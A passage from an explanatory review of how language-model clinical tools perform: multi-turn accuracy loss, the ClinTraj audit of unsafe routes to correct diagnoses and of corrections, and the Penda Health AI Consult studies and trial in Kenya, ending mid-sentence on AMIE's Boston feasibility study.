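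Newer models still lose accuracy when they receive information over the course of a conversation instead of all at once, but they lose less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test with newer models, the loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used similar tasks in September 2026. The loss was 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when it received everything at once but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model's score on single questions is a poor guide to how well it performs in a conversation.

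Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies cause later errors. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. In a separate test on 237 conversations that had gone wrong, replacing just one reply improved the result in 64% of them. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because when the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time.

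Most single replacements made no difference, and a reply's age did not predict whether it was harmful. This makes it hard to fix the problem by deleting old text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, lasted longer on a repetitive task when it could see only its most recent steps. But that task, unlike Mrs Pryce's care, did not depend on anything older. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem either.

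In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised code over eight rounds of requests. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later rounds rarely restored it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting a model look up documents improved its answers, but it still did worse when the question arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once. AMIE's guideline library may therefore not protect it from this problem.

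Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants, and they report a method that greatly reduces the loss. If they are right, designing the conversation better could help even without a better model.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

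*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations between patients and physicians from an online forum. The models answered each patient's questions in order, with their own earlier answers in view. GPT-4o scored the answers against the physicians' replies, from 0 (wrong) to 100 (fully correct). In a second run, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians'.

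| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after physicians' answers | Wrong after a correct answer | Wrong after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 6.3% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 22.0% | 40.9% |

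GPT-5 was about six times as likely to be wrong after a wrong answer as after a correct one. Some conversations are harder than others, so errors would cluster in them even if one error didn't cause the next. The second run supports this explanation. If the models' own mistakes had caused most of the decline, the physicians' answers should have brought the scores back up, but three of the five models did clearly worse with them. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores declined mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

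The second run is an imperfect test because the physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the replacement also removed a lot of detail. Munnangi and Savage say physicians still need to check GPT-4o's scoring. The conversations do not cover patients who return days later with a new symptom, which is when a family doctor would often find an earlier mistake.

### What a later visit can correct

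Repeated contact also brings new evidence, and many errors in primary care come to light that way. Suppose the nurse practitioner in April thinks there is an 80% chance that high glucose explains Mrs Pryce's tiredness. Suppose also that, once glucose has come down, tiredness persists in 20% of patients in whom glucose was the cause and in 80% of those with another cause. If she is still tired in August, the chance that glucose explains it falls to 50%:

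(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

If a blood count then shows new anaemia, and that finding is six times as likely when there is another cause, the chance falls to 14%. The two new observations have made the likely explanation unlikely. Rereading the April note would have left the chance at 80%, however often the record repeated it.

A model may repeat an error even after it receives new evidence. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, every message added a new detail, yet the models still relied on their earlier answers. But those messages mostly supplied missing details, whereas a clinical result can directly contradict a plan. The forum conversations are more encouraging, since in all five models more than half of the wrong answers were immediately followed by one that was at least partly right.

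Each extra visit is also a chance to order an unnecessary test or start another cascade, so more frequent visits are not always better. A visit is most useful for finding errors when the clinician has decided in advance what to look for. For example, the nurse practitioner could reduce the amlodipine in April and book a check of Mrs Pryce's ankles and blood pressure for three weeks later. If the swelling has gone down, that suggests the drug caused it. If it has stayed the same, Mrs Pryce needs further tests for another cause.

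## Auditing each decision and what follows a correction

Mrs Pryce's prescribing cascade ends in gout, which the doctor in December diagnoses correctly. The doctor would get full marks if only the diagnosis were scored, even though Mrs Pryce now has three prescriptions she should never have needed. Software can also reach a correct diagnosis after leaving out an urgent test or recommending that an unstable patient go home.

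The final diagnosis is also the part of a case that language models tend to handle best. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* measured how often models failed to give fully correct answers to questions about written cases. The failure rate was lowest for the final diagnosis but often exceeded 80% for the list of possible diagnoses, which guides what a doctor investigates next.

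Chen and colleagues therefore rated every decision leading up to the diagnosis, in an audit they call ClinTraj. They also corrected the systems' first errors and recorded what happened next.

### Replaying a case one checkpoint at a time

ClinTraj covers 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV (a database of American hospital records), and 108 written cases from *ASCENT*, a benchmark that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built from medical licensing exam questions.

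In the hospital cases, the decision points, which the researchers call checkpoints, are admission and each later day with new results. The AI system receives only the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions, not the treating doctors' thoughts or plans. At each checkpoint it lists possible diagnoses and recommends tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. At the last checkpoint it gives a final diagnosis.

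The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. Five were single models: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B, and the medical models MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The other two were teams of AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma. For the other two sources, the researchers tested only the four systems they could run on their own servers, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from one hospital department.

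Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each decision on two scales.

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Not ideal, but defensible | Mild and easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delay that lets the patient get worse |
| 3 | Not used | Severe, such as a risk of death or permanent injury |

A decision gets the score of its worst part, and a harm score of 2 or 3 makes it "potentially unsafe". Acceptability and harm have separate scales because an unjustified blood test, for example, may be unacceptable but nearly harmless. Omitting an action counts as unacceptable only if the action was due at that checkpoint or the system explicitly declined it.

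The judge had the patient's final diagnosis and a physician-written list of the disease's main risks. This information helps it spot dangerous omissions but could also bias its judgments with hindsight, so it was instructed to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time.

Ten people with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 complete trajectories, with three raters for each. The median score became the reference, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements. The sample included extra trajectories that the judge had flagged, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. If the clinicians rated 50 out of 200 similar trajectories, for example, each would count as four. The study's main rate is

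unsafe-route rate = Σ wEU / Σ wE

Here w is a trajectory's weight. E is 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 if not, and U is 1 if at least one earlier decision was potentially unsafe and 0 if none was. Among trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis, the rate is the share that included a potentially unsafe earlier decision.

### Unsafe routes to an acceptable diagnosis

The table gives this rate and the equivalent rate for unacceptable decisions, with 95% confidence intervals.

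| Source | Passed through a potentially unsafe decision | Passed through an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9 to 66.9) | 24.8% (16.3 to 36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5 to 87.5) | 51.0% (34.9 to 66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8 to 55.3) | 24.3% (18.5 to 32.0) |

The rates differ between sources partly because not every system worked on all three. For the three single models that did, the Chinese hospital rate was 63.6%. Case length also matters, because each extra decision is another chance to make an unsafe one. Hospital cases averaged about five or six checkpoints, and ASCENT cases fewer than three. When the researchers counted only the first two decisions before the final one in the Chinese cases, the rate was 40.5%, close to the ASCENT figure.

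GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision, so only about 59% of its cases had both an acceptable diagnosis and no potentially unsafe decision. These two figures are less direct than the overall rates because the researchers estimated them partly from clinicians' ratings of other systems' trajectories that the AI judge had given the same label. This method assumes that a label means the same for a strong system as for a weak one.

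Systems can also rank differently on diagnosis than on safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of its routes were unsafe.

Of the failures that clinicians identified in the Chinese cases, 42.0% were omitted time-critical actions and 15.0% were premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. The share of decisions with moderate or severe potential harm rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge, when an unsafe decision could send someone home too soon. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

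A standard test that shows a model the whole case would miss many of these problems. When Chen and colleagues gave the five single models the complete Chinese records from the start, the share of acceptable final diagnoses hardly changed. But the AI judge found that 51.2% of the earlier decisions explicitly relied on results that would not yet have existed in real care.

### Disagreement about harm

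The rates depend heavily on who rates the decisions. The AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The unsafe-route rate for the five single models in the Chinese cases would be 77.0% if based on the judge's ratings alone.

Clinicians also disagreed with one another. In a separate pilot, all ten raters assessed the same 50 first errors. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.16 for whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm and 0.04 for whether a decision was unacceptable.

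Mistaken ratings matter more for a whole trajectory than for a single decision, because one safe decision wrongly rated unsafe makes the whole trajectory count as unsafe. If the final ratings wrongly labelled 5% of safe decisions as unsafe, 19% of completely safe trajectories with four decisions would count as unsafe (1 - 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). Wrongly labelling unsafe decisions as safe would hide some unsafe trajectories. The confidence intervals account for which trajectories were sampled, but not for the possibility that another group of clinicians would set the threshold for harm differently.

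A check by three senior physicians is more reassuring. They reviewed a random 10% of the decisions that had not needed their help, and changed the rating of only 2.0% from safe to unsafe, acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse. However, they could see the raters' scores and were all authors of the study.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes another way to test an AI judge. The researchers put a known fault into a correct series of actions and check whether the judge detects it. They therefore know that there is a fault to find, but people still have to decide how much harm it could do.

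### Correcting the first error

For the second audit, Chen and colleagues stopped each trajectory at its first serious error and reran the next two checkpoints in three versions. The first gave no feedback, the second told the system only to reject its decision and reconsider, and the third gave a reasoned correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors from the three sources without knowing which feedback the system had received.

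| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Reasoned correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without explanation resolved hardly more errors than giving no feedback, so a clinician who only clicks "reject" may achieve very little. The same reasoned correction worked about as well in ordinary prose as in the structured version, so the content probably mattered more than the format.

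New unsafe problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a reasoned correction than after a bare rejection, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 19.1. Reasoned corrections probably increased these problems, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Altogether, 39.6% of errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning the system fixed the error, made a defensible decision and had no new unsafe problem within two checkpoints. In another 21.4%, it fixed the error but then had a new unsafe problem.

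The AI judge chose where to intervene, and the clinicians confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, the gap in new unsafe problems was 11 points, so false alarms do not explain the result. A language model drafted the corrections, so the experiment does not show how well a doctor's corrections would work.

### Do corrections go out of date?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the system keeps following a correction after the evidence has changed. For example, the system might be corrected on Monday to treat chest pain as a possible heart attack. If Tuesday's tests point to another cause, it may still recommend Monday's treatment.

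Their main evidence is that claims unsupported by the evidence at the new checkpoint made up 21% of new unsafe problems after a reasoned correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, unsupported claims occurred in about 6.3% of cases after a correction and 2.6% after a rejection. That difference of nearly 4 points is only a little over a third of the 10.5-point gap. The researchers also did not trace where each claim came from, so some may have had nothing to do with the correction.

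The timing also gives only weak support to the idea that corrections go out of date. If they did so gradually, the gap should widen as more results arrived. In the AI judge's ratings of the Chinese cases, the gap was 15.6 points at the next checkpoint and only slightly wider, at 16.8 points, by the second. A correction could go out of date as soon as the first new results came in, but the figures do not show it becoming much more harmful after that.

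Faulty corrections could account for more of the gap than Chen and colleagues suggest. They say new harm rarely came from a bad correction, but the clinicians rated only 72% of corrections as fully valid and judged that 9% introduced a new risk. If most of those risks led to unsafe decisions, they could explain much of the increase.

The way the study counts problems may also contribute, because a problem counts as new only if it is unrelated to the original error. If a system never orders a heart test, raters may attribute its later treatment mistakes to that omission. Once the test is done, raters can more easily count similar mistakes as new.

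Chen and colleagues propose tracing each unsafe recommendation back to its source and following cases for longer. A more direct test would compare cases given the same correction, with and without new results afterwards. If the extra harm disappeared in the cases without new results, that would be much stronger evidence that outdated corrections cause it.

### Harm from a single answer

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases closer to primary care. The researchers built 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Each AI system gave one answer per case, and the cases included no later visits.

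In tests run mainly in May and June 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. Every system did better than doing nothing, which would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. ClinTraj has no such baseline and did not rate the treating doctors' decisions, so its results can't show whether patients would be safer with or without the software.

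Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, which supports ClinTraj's finding that omissions are the main problem. But many of NOHARM's omissions concerned follow-up and advice to the patient, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A doctor might fill some of those gaps, although a patient who received the answer directly could not.

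The rates in the two studies are not comparable. NOHARM's figure covers only severe errors, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. ClinTraj's rate also includes moderate harm, and harm was assessed at several points in a case. NOHARM reports 95.5% agreement among its experts, but ratings counted as agreeing if all three fell within a three-point band on a nine-point scale, which is an easier standard than the kappa scores in ClinTraj.

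### Other stepwise tests

ASCENT, which supplied some of ClinTraj's cases, requires a model to list suspected disorders after each new batch of information. Choi and colleagues score the lists from 0 to 1, deducting marks for wrong or missing suggestions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.72 when it received the correct earlier answers at each step. When it received its own earlier answers, it scored 0.10 and did not recover at a later step from any of its 275 wrong answers.

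The published results suggest that this extreme result has a cause besides one error leading to others, because the score also fell by 0.52 at the first step, when there was no earlier answer to carry forward. In ClinTraj, older open models that saw their own earlier decisions still reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 56% to 78% of ASCENT cases, according to the AI judge. The two scoring methods differ, but those results make it hard to believe that models almost never recover.

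Other benchmarks test whether a model waits for enough evidence. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which covers psychiatry, a model that commits to a diagnosis receives no more information about the case. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reveals case reports one finding at a time and checks whether the model answers before the evidence is sufficient. These benchmarks can detect premature closure but do not rate the harm of the treatments and tests along the way.

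### What a primary care audit would need

Two of ClinTraj's three sources consist of cardiology admissions, and half of the Chinese patients were ready for discharge within two days. A missed heart attack can cause serious harm in that time, so the failure rates may not apply to someone whose diabetes treatment changes over a year.

Suitable test material is also scarce. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 5.5% of the queries in health AI benchmarks concerned managing chronic disease. Diabetes accounted for 1.3% and high blood pressure for 0.7%. In a national survey, chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices. The closest example on a longer timescale is from cancer care, where *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients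 and found that they often omitted necessary actions during follow-up.

A primary care version of ClinTraj would have to change how checkpoints work, because the hospital audit adds one only on days with new results. If Mrs Pryce missed her two-week kidney test, there would be no result and so no checkpoint, and nobody would check whether the software had detected the missed test. The primary care audit should add a checkpoint whenever a test or appointment is due, and the system should be able to see whether the patient attended. Clinicians would also need to agree on deadlines, because a two-week delay matters more for a potassium test after a new drug than for a routine cholesterol test.

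*Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* reports that most primary care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. The audit would therefore have to report unsafe decisions for all patients, not only for those with an acceptable diagnosis, and assess whether waiting was reasonable given what the doctor knew.

Safety-netting should have its own rating. *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice* lists two things to tell the patient besides warning signs and when to return: that the diagnosis is uncertain, and how the illness is likely to develop. Raters could check for each of these, and for a named person responsible for follow-up, which *Governing the attention dividend* includes in its description of safety-netting. They would probably still disagree about the quality of safety-netting,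 because there are no widely accepted guidelines on how best to do it, as *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* notes.

Even with these changes, a replay of old records could not supply the result of a test that nobody performed, or show a patient getting worse after bad advice, so it would still measure only potential harm. Simulated patients could respond to the software's choices, but only as realistically as their developers had designed them to. Running the software silently alongside current visits would show whether it detects missed tests and appointments in time.

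## What happened in live primary care

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, and has more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, provide most of the care. A tool called AI Consult checks their decisions as they write their notes. Researchers have studied it three times with real patients. Unlike studies that replay old records, these can follow whether patients get better or worse after the advice.

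### Green, yellow and red

The tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) runs whenever a clinician finishes one part of the electronic record and moves on. The parts are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs. The software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and some example responses. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.

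| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the decision as it was.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking each part of the visit also lets the clinician correct an early error before later decisions depend on it. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert because they affect the choice of tests and the diagnosis.

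Penda chose the thresholds partly for practical reasons. In early testing, the tool gave too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed clinicians' working habits too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

### Fewer errors after coaching

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers March and April, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

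| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

Clinicians often ignored the red alerts during the first month. At the start, in 35% to 40% of visits, at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. The rate was similar for clinicians without the tool, whose visits the software checked without showing them the results. Penda found that the system responded slowly when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so the alert might appear after the patient had already collected the medicines.

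Engineers made the software faster, and Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to encourage use of the tool and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 13% afterwards.

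The later result therefore combines the effects of the advice, the faster software and the coaching. A clinic that installed the same tool without coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group may have been making better decisions, or may have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

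### What the physicians could judge from notes

The physicians who counted errors saw only the notes, so they could count an error when a clinician had asked about a symptom but not recorded the answer. A reminder to record it would remove that error without changing the patient's care. This may help explain why errors in history and examination fell the most.

The error rates were also very high. Judging from the published figures, the physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of those without AI Consult and 49% of those with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the high starting rate and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than expected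 by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Because the raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but it also makes the error rates uncertain.

The colours were only a rough guide to quality. This table compares the last colour for each part of the record with the physicians' ratings.

| | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
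|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

A third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error. The colour for tests had no clear relation to errors, which matters for a patient like Mrs Pryce because a missing blood test can affect decisions for months.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Staff safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

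### Harmful advice in the final notes

Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined whether the advice itself was harmful. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. These records predate the traffic-light version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, and come from an earlier version that gave advice only when a clinician asked for it.

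The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records (8.0%), a risk in the clinician's first notes had completely gone by the final version. The model hallucinated in 50 records, mostly by expanding an abbreviation wrongly or confusing drug names.

Subtracting 67 from 118 does not show that the tool made 51 patients safer, because one serious new risk could outweigh several minor ones that clinicians removed. A recommendation in the notes also does not prove that the patient received the treatment or came to harm.

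Clinicians kept fewer than half of the harmful recommendations (48 of 115) out of the final notes. They did not accept every recommendation, because they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all records. Agweyu and colleagues express concern that clinicians took up harmful and helpful advice unevenly.

Advice that agreed with guidelines was not always safe either. The physicians judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of the 1,469 records, so at least 101 records must have contained both advice that agreed with guidelines and a harmful recommendation. A drug that a guideline generally recommends may be dangerous for a particular patient because of something else in their record.

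### A randomised trial with 9,691 patients

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), tested whether the traffic-light version helped patients recover. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

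The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

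Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, so an odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult.

### Why adjustment reversed the result

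The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients across clinics is a likely cause. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment failed more often at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group than of the other group, AI Consult would look worse in the raw totals.

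An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The failure rate is a fifth lower with AI at each clinic but higher overall, because two-thirds of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted analysis is the better guide here because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. Randomising 103 clinicians makes such imbalances more likely than randomising thousands of patients individually.

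The adjusted result still doesn't show that AI Consult helped, because the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

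The trial also does not show that the two kinds of care are equivalent, because the researchers did not decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can be "integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The trial paper's abstract also calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that observing no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

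### How many patients a clear answer would need

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate was an ambitious target for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. A standard formula gives the total number of patients needed to detect a smaller effect:

N = 2 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)² × 1.5 / 0.9

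p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. The number 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.5 allows for similarities between patients who see the same clinician, and the 0.9 allows for losing 10% of patients. Both of these come from the trial's own plan.

| Change to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | About 7,700 (the trial's target was 9,000) |
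| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.75% | About 154,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | About 182,000 |

The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. In the third row, treatment failures fall by about as much as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. The last row is close to the trial's result of 17 admissions or deaths in the group without AI and 14 in the AI group. The trial paper also cites simulations suggesting that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

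At the trial's pace of recruitment, enrolling 182,000 patients would take more than four years. By then, Penda would probably have replaced the model being tested. A trial of higher-risk patients, such as those with several chronic conditions, could be smaller, but its result might not apply to everyone who visits a clinic.

### Good advice, partly followed

The trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

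The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed it fully or partly. Since most of the advice was sound, the most likely problem is that clinicians acted on one part of it and left out another. For example, a clinician might have ordered a recommended test but also given an unnecessary antibiotic, and a simple count of accepted alerts might have recorded this as a success.

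These figures can't show how many errors AI Consult missed, because the panel reviewed only visits with red alerts. They also don't show that the advice became safer after 2024, when the earlier review found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of records, because that review used a different version of the tool, covered all kinds of advice and defined harm differently.

### Better notes without better chronic care

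Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. In 2,000 visits that the experts reviewed, the odds of a higher rating with AI Consult were 1.74 times the odds without it for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Clinicians could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect the AI's wording more than the clinician's reasoning. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

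The trial found no gain in care for high blood pressure or diabetes.

| | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 | 23 of 132 | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
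| Tested for diabetes after being identified | 5.8% | 5.1% | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
| Started treatment after a diabetes diagnosis | 25 of 33 | 24 of 32 | 0.80 (0.01 to 59.3) |

The confidence intervals are too wide to show that AI Consult made this care worse, except possibly for identifying patients at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have identified some of those patients as already having diabetes. Almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in both groups, which gives this explanation little support, although those counts may leave out people diagnosed earlier.

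About 19 out of 20 patients identified as at risk did not get a diabetes test, both in the group with AI Consult and in the group without it. This is an error of omission near the start of a long series of decisions. Without the test, clinicians cannot diagnose the disease, start treatment or check whether the treatment works.

The tool cost about four US cents per patient. Average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it, although the share of patients with a fever who received antibiotics hardly changed. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The estimated saving accounts for the cost of running the model, but not the costs of building the system, maintaining it and training staff.

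### AMIE in a Boston clinic

After tests with actors, Google's conversational system AMIE has also been used with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

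Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and told them which diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received a transcript and a summary. One hundred patients completed the conversation, and the analysis covers the 98 who then had their appointment.

A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. The supervisors stopped none of the conversations, but they stepped in with comments three times, once to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. They also spoke with each patient afterwards to correct any errors, so the study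 does not show what would have happened if patients had left with only what AMIE had told them.

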